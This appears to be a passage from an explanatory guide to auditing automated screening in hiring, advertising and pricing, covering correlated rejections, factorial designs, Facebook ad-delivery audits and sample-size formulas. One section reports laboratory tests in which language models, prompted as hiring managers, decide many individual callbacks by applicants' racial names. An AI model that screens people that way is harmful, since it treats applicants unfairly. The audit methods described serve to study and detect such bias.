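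The discrepancy grows with the number of applications. Ten independent employers would all reject 5.4 per cent of these applicants, against a baseline of 0.1 per cent, which is more than the 4 per cent in the pymetrics data. The example doesn't fit those data closely, since it predicts 21 per cent for four applications and the real figure was 10 per cent, but it shows that differences between applicants alone can produce an excess this large.

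Everyone in the pymetrics data faced the same vendor's software, but it is unclear how much of the excess the software caused. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

The baseline comes from an overlapping team's earlier paper, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). The team deliberately made no allowance for some cases being harder than others, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. Their results show that outcomes can depart far from the baseline without a common vendor. Systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 22, 26 and 47 per cent of one set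 of speech recordings. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on 2.7 per cent of recordings, but they did so on 12.9 per cent. Dermatologists who judged images of skin conditions also succeeded and failed on the same images more often than independence predicts, and their results were more alike than those of the diagnostic models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined agreement among 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once the baseline allowed some questions to be harder than others.

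This correction can also hide real monoculture, because the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the same answers. If a group of near-identical models all get a question wrong, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type to predict people's incomes and found no clear excess agreement when they analysed those models alone. The excess appeared only after they added other types of model. In hiring, applicants take the place of questions. An auditor with results from only one vendor's customers cannot tell a weak applicant from one whom that vendor's software scores too low. The auditor also needs results from employers that don't use that vendor.

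### The comparison with a correspondence audit

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the largest correspondence audit of American employers, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The baseline predicted joint rejections in this audit well (χ² = 20.05, p = 0.69).

| Applications per fictitious applicant | Number of applicants | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
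|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. But they acknowledge that the audit generally did not send exactly the same CV to several positions, so they had to treat two CVs as one applicant if they matched on the features the audit was testing, such as name, race, gender and club memberships, even though the home addresses differed.

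*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) says the researchers also randomly assigned each fictitious applicant's education and previous jobs. The same fictitious applicant could therefore have a better work history at one company than at the next, whereas a real person takes the same strengths and weaknesses to every employer. Random assignment removes most of the lasting inequality between applicants that would make unconnected employers agree. It would also hide much of the effect of a shared model that scored work history. The result shows that the baseline works when little about an applicant stays the same from one application to the next, which is not the case for the people in the pymetrics data.

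### Grouping employers by vendor

An auditor can control for differences between applicants by sending the same CVs to employers with different vendors. The auditor first finds out which vendor each employer uses, from press releases or from links like the one that led Erin Kistler to Eightfold. The auditor then writes a set of varied but equally strong CVs and sends each one to four similar vacancies, two at customers of vendor A and two at customers of vendor B. This gives two pairs of employers with the same vendor and four pairs with different vendors.

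If some of the CVs turn out to be weaker than others, joint rejections will rise both in pairs of employers that share a vendor and in pairs that don't. Shared software should raise them further only in the pairs that share a vendor. One vendor's customers may also be stricter overall, so the auditor has to compare joint rejections in each kind of pair with what the employers' individual rejection rates predict.

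No published audit appears to have tested whether employers that share a vendor reject the same applicants. One difficulty is that the auditor cannot randomly assign vendors to employers. If banks tend to buy from vendor A and retailers from vendor B, two banks may reject the same applicants because they want similar people. Matching vacancies by industry and occupation helps. An employer that changes vendor offers a better comparison, because if the software influences its decisions, they should start to resemble those of the new vendor's other customers.

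Auditors may also learn little from the vendor's name about who or what makes the decision. In a survey of 1,725 recruiters, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) found that 12.1 per cent used applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and manages applications, for all screening tasks, while 20.3 per cent did not use them at all. If 12.1 per cent of a vendor's customers left all screening to its software, the chance that both employers in a random pair did so would be only about 1.5 per cent.

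Even employers that rely on the software may apply it differently. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a hypothetical employer that sets its own filtering thresholds on a vendor's platform, which contains a model that another firm developed. With different thresholds, two customers of the same vendor may reject different people. Employers may also share a model without knowing it, even if they use different vendors. Privacy International found that some software scores the same CV differently each time, which further weakens the correlation.

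Later decisions can also conceal a shared ranking, which is another reason to record the first screening result. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if two firms work down the same list and each hires one person, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second, so the firms make opposite decisions about that person despite using identical software.

Sending one CV to several customers of the same vendor also makes it more likely that someone will notice the CV is fake. Braun and colleagues applied for only one vacancy at about 71 per cent of the firms in their audit, which reduced the chance that a firm would notice similar CVs. That precaution does not help if the vendor compares files across its customers. If the vendor flagged the CV as fake, all of those customers could reject it as a result.

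Bommasani and colleagues avoided most of these problems because they had the vendor's own recommendations and could track each applicant by a unique number. Their study shows that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show that outsiders can detect it. Bommasani told Smith that because hiring software tools work inside firms, it is "hard to detect their traces from aggregate labor market data".

An outsider usually sees only the employer's final response, and the pattern is much weaker there. Suppose two employers use the same model, which recommends 58.2 per cent of applicants, and each independently interviews one in five of the people it recommends and nobody else. Then 79.0 per cent of applicants will get rejections from both employers. If the models were unrelated but equally strict, the figure would be 78.1 per cent. Detecting this difference would take many hundreds of CVs, each sent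 to both employers in a pair.

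## Finding which inputs drive the decision

Once an auditor is fairly sure that software makes a decision, the next step is to find out which inputs affect the decision. The obvious approach is to change a single feature of one application and see whether the outcome changes. If the program applies a fixed rule, one changed outcome is enough to show that the feature matters for that application. If its results vary, as Talenteria's scores did, the auditor has to send many copies of each version and compare success rates.

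Changing one feature at a time can fail when either of two faults is enough for a rejection. Suppose a program rejects anyone who lacks a driving licence or has been out of work for more than a year. If the auditor starts with an applicant who has both problems, fixing only one still leads to a rejection, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the program ignores both features. Starting with an applicant who has neither problem and introducing each one separately would reveal both effects.

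### Varying several features at once

In a factorial design, the auditor sends applications with every combination of the features being tested. Two features with two values each make four versions of the application, three make eight, and ten make 1,024. When there are that many versions, auditors usually set each feature at random in every application, as Kessler and colleagues did with grades, work experience and skills. Most combinations never occur, but the auditor can still estimate each feature's average effect.

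A factorial design also gives more precise estimates from the same number of applications. Suppose an auditor has 800 applications and three features to test. Changing one feature at a time requires four versions of 200 applications each, so every estimate compares 200 applications with 200 others. A factorial design has eight versions of 100 applications each, so every estimate compares the 400 applications that have one value of a feature with the 400 that have the other. This reduces the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's chance error) by about 29 per cent.

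Interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, are harder to measure. The auditor has to estimate the effect of the first feature at each value of the second and then subtract one estimate from the other. This difference has twice the standard error of an average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many applications.

An invented example shows why auditors should vary features separately. An auditor sends rental applications to agents who all use the same screening software. Half the applicants live in postcode A and half in postcode B. For realism, the auditor gives each group an income typical of its area, £45,000 in A and £25,000 in B. The software approves 71 per cent of applicants from A and 30 per cent from B. This gap could reflect postcode, income or both, so the auditor repeats the test, varying the two separately.

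| Invented figures | Income of £25,000 | Income of £45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode A | 62 of 200 approved (31%) | 142 of 200 approved (71%) |
| Postcode B | 60 of 200 approved (30%) | 140 of 200 approved (70%) |

The higher income raises the approval rate by 40 percentage points in both postcodes, while living in A raises it by only one point at both incomes. Almost all of the original 41-point gap therefore came from income. The remaining point could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +7. The auditor can therefore rule out a large postcode effect, but not a small one.

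The average can also hide differences between income groups. If the software had approved only 20 of the 200 lower-income applicants from B, postcode would make a difference of 21 points at the lower income and one point at the higher. The average effect would be 11 points, which is inaccurate for both groups.

Software that ignores postcode can still treat the two areas differently in practice. If people in B really earn less, an income rule will reject more of them. The factorial test shows which input the software uses, but the first test uses realistic incomes, so it is a better guide to what happens to the people who live there.

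### Searching for a threshold

If a program has a fixed income cut-off, the auditor can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose an applicant earning £25,000 fails and one earning £45,000 passes. The next applicant earns £35,000. If that one passes, the cut-off is between £25,000 and £35,000, and the auditor tries £30,000. Five applications narrow the original £20,000 range to £625.

One misleading result sends every later step of the search into the wrong half. If each result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, perhaps because a recruiter sometimes overrides the software, all five will be right only 59 per cent of the time. Sending three applications at each step and going with the majority raises this to 87 per cent. If errors are more common than that, sending applications across the whole range of incomes and looking for the point where the approval rate climbs works better.

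The cut-off may also depend on another input, such as the rent. An auditor who finds an income cut-off of £36,000 for a flat that costs £1,200 a month should repeat the search for a more expensive flat. If the cut-off is £45,000 when the rent is £1,500, the rule is probably that income must be at least two and a half times the annual rent. Where software ranks applicants and passes only the top few, there is no fixed cut-off, because each result depends on who else applies.

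### When several parties shape the outcome

Even a well-measured effect does not show who is responsible for it. An employer may have entered a licence requirement into a vendor's software, or the vendor's model may have learned to favour people with a licence. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in online advertising, where the advertiser, the platform and rival advertisers all influence who sees a job advertisement.

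The advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as maximizing views or clicks. Whenever a user in that audience opens the site, the platform holds an automatic auction for the ad space. On Facebook, an ad's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. The platform calculates the chance of a response and the quality score, and usually sets the bid for the advertiser.

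Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertiser had caused the gender difference in executive coaching advertisements, because they saw the advertisements only as users. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran their own advertisements on Facebook, spending more than $8,500. This let them hold the advertiser's choices constant, because they had made those choices themselves.

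Ali and colleagues first tested the effect of budget by running identical advertisements, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who were shown the advertisements were more than 55 per cent male at very low budgets and less than 45 per cent male at high ones. A likely explanation is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. This can happen even if the platform does not predict who will like the advertisement. In their other experiments, they therefore kept the budget the same within each comparison.

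Next the researchers compared an advertisement for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics, removing and restoring parts of each. With only a web link and a blank image, the bodybuilding audience was 48 per cent male and the cosmetics audience was 40 per cent male. Adding the text or headline changed little. Adding the image made the bodybuilding audience more than 75 per cent male and the cosmetics audience more than 90 per cent female. When they swapped the images six and a half hours into a run, the gender split reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

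That suggested Facebook's software was analysing the images itself instead of relying on who clicked. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Across all US users, the invisible male images went to an audience about 60 per cent male, and the invisible female images to one about 45 per cent male. The visible versions produced almost the same split. Users could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so the test showed that the image was an input and that the software itself was using it.

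The researchers then used a factorial design, advertising eleven kinds of job with each of five images, which showed a Black man, a Black woman, a White man, a White woman or nobody. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90 per cent male and up to 72 per cent White. The audience was up to 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs and up to 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. All the advertisements ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so rival advertisers cannot explain the differences.

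### Separating the platform's choice from lawful differences

Facebook could still have argued that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. American law lets employers advertise on the basis of genuine qualifications, so an uneven audience is not necessarily discriminatory. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing advertisements for jobs that need similar qualifications but whose workforces have different gender mixes.

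| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (more than 50% female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% female in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% female in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can usually deliver groceries. If a platform considers only qualifications, the advertisements for the two jobs should reach about the same proportion of women, even if more men than women in the audience can drive. If the platform has learned from the existing workforce or from past clicks, the Instacart advertisement should reach a higher proportion of women.

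The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences per pair. LinkedIn reports viewers' county but not their gender, so the researchers used public voter records to upload lists with only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half. A viewer's county then revealed their gender. The researchers reversed the halves for some audiences.

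On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. On LinkedIn, only one of nine was significant, and only barely. If LinkedIn treated every pair equally, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of at least one such result in nine tests.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem. In one run, women made up 49 per cent of the identifiable audience for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. With 474 and 426 identifiable views, the difference had to exceed about 6.5 points to be significant. LinkedIn also hides a county's figures when they are very small, so the gender was unknown for 31 to 44 per cent of the views in that audience. Facebook's skew was large enough to show up in samples of this kind, but they could miss a smaller one on LinkedIn.

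Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's objective caused the skew. They had first asked for "conversions", meaning people likely to apply. They then repeated the Facebook tests, asking instead to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each kind of job at least two of the three comparisons were still significant. Asking for likely applicants may therefore worsen the skew, but the platform produces some of it without that request.

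Neither audit shows that Facebook used gender as an input. A system that predicts clicks from users' past behaviour could produce the same skew without any record of their gender.

### What Meta has changed

In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta, Facebook's owner, settled and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts the advertiser's bids so that the two groups match more closely. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) notes that Meta also volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements.

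The settlement defines variance as half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible views and its share of the actual ones. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but 40 and 60 per cent of the actual ones, the variance is 10 per cent. Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views when measured by estimated race, and for 91.7 per cent when measured by gender.

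Outsiders could test the system because the advertiser switches it on by labelling an advertisement as housing. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10 per cent in every unlabelled advertisement and below 10 per cent in every labelled one. For gender, the variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 unlabelled advertisements, so there was less to correct.

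The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the labelled advertisements. This assumes that the system works, and may make the labelled advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But the choice of baseline cannot explain why the label brought advertisements that were skewed in different directions to a similar racial mix.

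Labelling an advertisement as a job or credit offer had much less effect than labelling it as housing. A hair-product advertisement reached an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black without a label, 55 to 60 per cent Black with the job or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent Black with the housing label. The researchers tested only this one advertisement, on three audiences, and it was not for a job. Still, the result suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where the settlement did not apply.

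The correction also meant that labelled advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people for the same budget, on average across all the pairs, and each person reached cost 12 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less often, so a lower variance does not mean that the under-served group saw more advertisements. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight of the system would run through 27 June 2026.

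In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted Facebook's job advertising algorithm, which mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, as CNN's Carlotta Dotto reported. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness. A lawyer for the organisation that brought the case said Global Witness had paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

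France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) also applied the pairing method to education. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, used that research in a lawsuit against Meta in Washington, D.C., according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads*. The group alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users and public colleges' ads towards White users. The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta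 for Discrimination in Advertising*.

### Job recommendations and grocery prices

Job boards also choose which vacancies to show each user. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn (2024) created pairs of fictitious profiles on four Chinese job boards. The profiles in each pair differed only in gender, and the researchers compared the jobs that each board recommended to only one of them.

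Compared with the jobs shown only to men, those shown only to women offered slightly lower wages, asked for less experience and came from smaller firms. The wording differed far more, with 0.58 standard deviations more explicitly female language in the jobs shown only to women.

Because the researchers set the gender field themselves, this is more direct evidence about an input than the Facebook audits provide. But it does not show why the field mattered. A board might match gender with words in the advertisements, or learn from which applicants recruiters contacted in the past. In the second case, employers' preferences would affect women through the board's software, and researchers could not separate the employers' influence from the board's by changing the profiles.

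An audit of the grocery delivery company Instacart had the opposite problem. It found a clear difference in outcomes but did not identify an input that explained it. Consumer Reports, the policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the media organisation More Perfect Union published the audit, *Same Cart, Different Price*, in December 2025. For the audit, 437 volunteers in four American cities checked the prices of the same groceries at the same shops at the same time. Nearly three-quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and at most 23 per cent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

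Checking prices at the same moment rules out ordinary changes over time, but it does not show why one volunteer paid more than another. The volunteers, like those in Hannak and colleagues' shopping study, differed in too many ways at once. Suppose an auditor compared prices with 20 characteristics, such as age, income and type of device. If the characteristics were independent and none of them affected the price, the auditor would still have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck.

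Instacart said that retailers set the prices, and that the differences came from random tests that used no personal data. If so, no customer characteristic explained the differences. Asking the same volunteers to shop again would not have settled whether this was true, because a company can assign a customer to a price group at random and keep the customer there, as Expedia did with its versions of the site. A better test would randomly assign shopping histories to new accounts. If accounts with one kind of history consistently got higher prices, random price groups could not explain it.

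Later that month, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Instacart's pricing tool. On 22 December the company announced that it was ending all tests in which shoppers saw different prices for the same item at the same shop. An auditor who repeats the study may therefore find no differences, but that would not be evidence against the original result.

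### Laboratory audits of language models

An auditor who suspects that employers screen with a language model can buy access to the same model and test it directly. This is far cheaper than applying for jobs, and the employers can't notice the test. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) imitated the large correspondence audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, using 14 models instead of 108 companies. They matched four pairs of applicants to each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each model judged every pair, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

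In the original field audit, employers favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, favoured them by 2.12 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them significantly favoured Black names.

| Model | Release | Callback gap (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
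| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence that newer models do not favour White names covers models from eight companies, but the evidence about the older generation comes from a single model.

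The gaps also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. A gap of 3.01 points means the model favoured the Black name in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in roughly 1,460. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable answer every time, so few of these differences should be random. A model can therefore have almost no average racial gap and still decide many individual cases by the name.

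Gao and colleagues tested each model with only one prompt. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it the name along with the rest of the profile, and required a one-word answer. For some of the newer models, they also switched off reasoning before the answer. An employer's system might remove names, ask for a score on each requirement, or compare applicants with one another, and any of these could change the gap. The researchers write that bias depends on how a model is prompted, but they did not measure by how much.

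An audit's result can also depend on whether it measures candidates' scores or their ranks. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking model that they considered representative of those in commercial recruitment software. They used 100 invented candidates for five jobs and varied details such as gender, age and disability. The scores stayed within the researchers' limits, but the changes in rank were borderline. When many candidates have similar scores, a tiny change can move one of them past several others. An employer that interviews the top ten would therefore produce different outcomes from one that interviews everybody above a fixed score, even with the same model.

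A laboratory audit is most useful for deciding what to test in the field. If a model reacts strongly to a certain kind of degree across many prompts, an auditor can put that degree into real applications. If employers known to use the model then react the same way, the two results support each other. The laboratory result alone does not show whether a given employer uses the model.

### Why the size of a gap does not identify software

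A match between the gap in a field audit and the gaps that models show in the laboratory does not establish that software made the decisions, because gaps also vary a great deal between jobs. Braun and colleagues rated occupations by how far employers have to rely on subjective judgement when they choose whom to contact. The gap between White men and other applicants was about two percentage points in jobs that left little to judgement, and larger in jobs that left more. In management jobs, Black men had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as White men got from five.

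Their explanation is that employers assess minority applicants less accurately than other applicants when judging by impression, but assess everyone equally well on tests and certificates. The gap would then grow with the weight an employer gives to impressions. A comparison between different jobs cannot prove this explanation.

A gap of about two points could therefore come from recruiters using a checklist, a program applying the same checklist, or a language model like GPT-3.5-turbo. A gap of zero could come from a program that never receives the name or from a careful recruiter. If an employer replaces its recruiters with software, its gap may shrink only because it has adopted fixed criteria, which the recruiters could also have used.

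### Rules that fit the same results

An auditor can never test every possible applicant, so more than one rule will usually fit the results. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of applicant, and there are 256 possible rules for accepting or rejecting them. After testing six of the eight kinds, an auditor still has four rules that fit every result. Ten features make 1,024 kinds of applicant, and testing a thousand of them without error would still leave more than 16 million rules. Most of those rules are absurd, and an auditor can reasonably prefer a simple one, but that preference rests on an assumption about how people write software, not on the test results.

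The rental example has the same weakness. If the auditor had only tested flats at £1,200 a month, a minimum income of £36,000 and a minimum of two and a half times the annual rent would have given identical results. The auditor would have had no reason to choose the second rule, and would have wrongly predicted the outcome for an applicant earning £40,000 who wanted a flat at £1,500 a month.

More tests do not help with inputs that the auditor cannot set. The lawsuit against Eightfold alleges that it scores people partly on their social media profiles. If it does, it may give every invented applicant the same default value because they have no profiles, and the auditor will see no sign that the input exists. Real volunteers have profiles, but an auditor cannot change one entry in a volunteer's profile and leave the rest as it was.

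## How many tests are needed, and what they can say about one organisation

An auditor who compares two versions of an application needs enough tests to tell a real difference in callbacks from chance. The number of tests depends mainly on the size of that difference, so the auditor should first decide on the smallest difference worth finding.

Auditors conventionally set the significance level at 5 per cent, which means that if the feature has no effect, they will wrongly find one 5 per cent of the time. They usually aim for a statistical power of 80 per cent, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

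### Separate groups and pairs

In an unpaired design, the auditor sends each version to a different set of employers. The standard formula, which the *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* takes from a 1981 textbook by J. L. Fleiss, gives the number of applications needed in each group:

n = [A√(2p(1 − p)) + B√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the callback rates the auditor expects for the two versions, and p is their average. A is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance, and B is 0.84 for 80 per cent power.

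If the callback rates are 10 and 8 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,210 applications in each group, or 6,420 in total. If the rates are 10 and 6 per cent, about 720 in each group are enough. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more applications to detect.

In a paired design, the auditor sends both versions to each employer and analyses the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the first version alone succeeds in b pairs and the second alone in c pairs, the test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Bertrand and Mullainathan's split of 111 to 46 gives 26.9, although they sent most employers four CVs instead of two.

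The number of pairs needed, according to Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual entry for a statistics program, is approximately:

n = [A√k + B√(k − g²)]² ÷ g²

In this formula, k is the share of discordant pairs, g is the gap between the two callback rates, and A and B are the same as before. Suppose the rates are again 10 and 8 per cent and 6 per cent of pairs are discordant, so that the first version alone gets a callback in 4 per cent of pairs and the second alone in 2 per cent. The auditor then needs about 1,175 pairs, or 2,350 applications, little more than a third of the unpaired total. About 70 of those pairs will be discordant.

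Pairing helps because employers differ so much in how often they respond. Some have already filled the job and answer nobody, while others call almost everyone. In an unpaired test, one version of the application may by chance go to more of the employers who call almost everyone. Pairing sends both versions to the same employer, so these differences cancel out.

The large correspondence audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, shows how much pairing can reduce the number of applications needed. They sent applications in pairs with one Black and one White name, but assigned sex at random without balancing it within each vacancy. About half of the applications had Black names and about half had female names, yet the standard error was 0.17 percentage points for the effect of race and 0.30 for that of sex. Measuring the effect of race as precisely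 without pairing would have taken about three times as many applications.

The saving depends on how similar the two results in a pair tend to be, which the correlation between them measures. For callback rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the formulas give these figures:

| Discordant pairs | Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.76 | 780 | 1,560 |
| 6% | 0.64 | 1,175 | 2,350 |
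| 10% | 0.39 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 16.4% | 0 | 3,220 | 6,440 |

In the last row, the employer's responses to the two applications are uncorrelated, so pairing saves no applications. If the two applications compete for a single interview, the correlation may be negative, and the paired test will then need more applications than the unpaired one.

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) examined this problem in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, using data from an audit of how a misdemeanour arrest record affects job applications. They warn that power falls as the share of discordant pairs rises, and that researchers can rarely know this share in advance. They therefore advise care at the design stage. An auditor who expects 6 per cent of pairs to be discordant and sends 1,175 pairs will have only about 51 per cent power if the true share is 12 per cent. The auditor can run a small pilot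 to get a rough idea of the share, then calculate the sample size for several plausible values to see how much a wrong guess would matter. The paper also gives formulas for audits with more than two versions of an application, and for outcomes with more than two categories, such as an interview, a rejection or silence.

### When only some employers use software

An audit for automation often needs a much larger sample, because a probe should affect only the employers that automate the decision. Suppose a probe raises the callback rate by d at those employers, who make up a share s of the total, and has no effect at the others. The average effect is then s × d. Halving s halves the average effect, which roughly quadruples the sample needed.

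The next table assumes that the callback rate is 10 per cent without the probe, and that the probe raises it by ten percentage points wherever software decides.

| Employers that automate (s) | Average effect (s × d) | Applications needed per group, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 200 |
| 50% | 5 points | 690 |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 2,510 |
| 12.5% | 1.25 points | 9,540 |

If few employers automate screening, a probe's effect is hard to detect even when it doubles the callback rate at those that do. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing employers known to use a screening vendor.

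The average effect also cannot show how common automation is. An average of two points could mean that a fifth of employers automate and the probe adds ten points at those employers, or that all employers automate and it adds two points at each. Sending one pair to each of another thousand employers would measure the average more precisely but would not distinguish these cases.

To separate s from d, the auditor has to test each employer more than once and measure how much the effect varies between employers. In the first case, the effect is ten points at some employers and zero at the rest, so its standard deviation is four points. In the second case, every employer reacts equally and the standard deviation is zero. Kline and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of decision-makers that react at all:

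share ≥ mean² ÷ (mean² + variance)

With a mean of two points and a standard deviation of four, the minimum share is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 20 per cent. The true share equals this minimum if every automated employer reacts to the same degree, and is higher if some react more than others. The formula uses the variance of the true effects, so the auditor first has to subtract the variation that chance adds to each employer's results. This requires at least two applications of each version per employer.

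### Judging one employer from a few applications

A study of a whole market can average out the chance variation in each employer's responses. That is much harder when an auditor is studying one employer that has received only a few applications.

Suppose an employer receives two applications with White names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two White applicants. If race made no difference, each of the six possible pairs of applicants would be equally likely to get the two callbacks, so the chance of this result would be one in six. That is well above the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, even though this is the most suspicious pattern four applications can produce.

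Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, use results from other employers to help judge each one. They treat a correspondence audit as a large collection of small experiments and estimate how callback rates are distributed across them. That distribution is the starting point for judging each employer. It serves the same purpose as the assumed 30 per cent in the calculation for a fast night-time rejection, but is estimated from data.

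Kline and Walters first applied the method to 1,112 vacancies from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. In 34 per cent of the vacancies where employers called back two of the four applicants, they called both White applicants and neither Black one. Kline and Walters estimated that employers treated the races equally in at most 56 per cent of these two-callback vacancies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an employer who called back only the two White applicants treats the races equally is therefore at most (1/6 × 0.56) ÷ 0.34, or about 27 per cent.

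The figure of 56 per cent comes from comparing the observed callback patterns with those that equal treatment would produce. An employer that ignores race and makes two callbacks will choose one applicant of each race two-thirds of the time. If only 40 per cent of employers making two callbacks split them this way, at most 60 per cent could be ignoring race (0.40 ÷ 0.67), because a larger share would have produced more even splits. Kline and Walters obtained a tighter limit by using all the callback patterns together.

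They also used data from two other experiments. Nunley and colleagues sent four applications to each of 2,305 American advertisements for new graduates, and Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vasquez sent eight to each of 802 jobs in Mexico. In the Mexican data, at least 97 per cent of the jobs that called back all four women and none of the four men were discriminating against men. Doubling the number of applications per job made the conclusions about individual jobs much more certain.

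The verdict also depends on how the analyst estimates the pooled distribution. For the graduate jobs, the same kind of calculation implied that at least 85 per cent of employers who called back two White applicants and no Black ones were discriminating. Kline and Walters then fitted a simpler model, in which a job either does not discriminate or does so to a fixed degree. With this model, they estimated that only 17 per cent of all jobs discriminated, but very heavily. The figure for employers who called back two White applicants and no Black ones fell to 62 per cent, below the earlier minimum. It was 79 per cent if the White applicants had weak CVs and the Black applicants had strong ones.

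They used the simpler model to calculate how often an auditor would be right. The auditor accuses an employer only if the probability of discrimination exceeds 80 per cent, which is the best rule if a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed case (4 ÷ (4 + 1)). With four applications per job, almost no employer reaches that threshold. With ten, the auditor detects discrimination in about 7.5 per cent of the jobs where the employer discriminates, and makes a false accusation in fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others.

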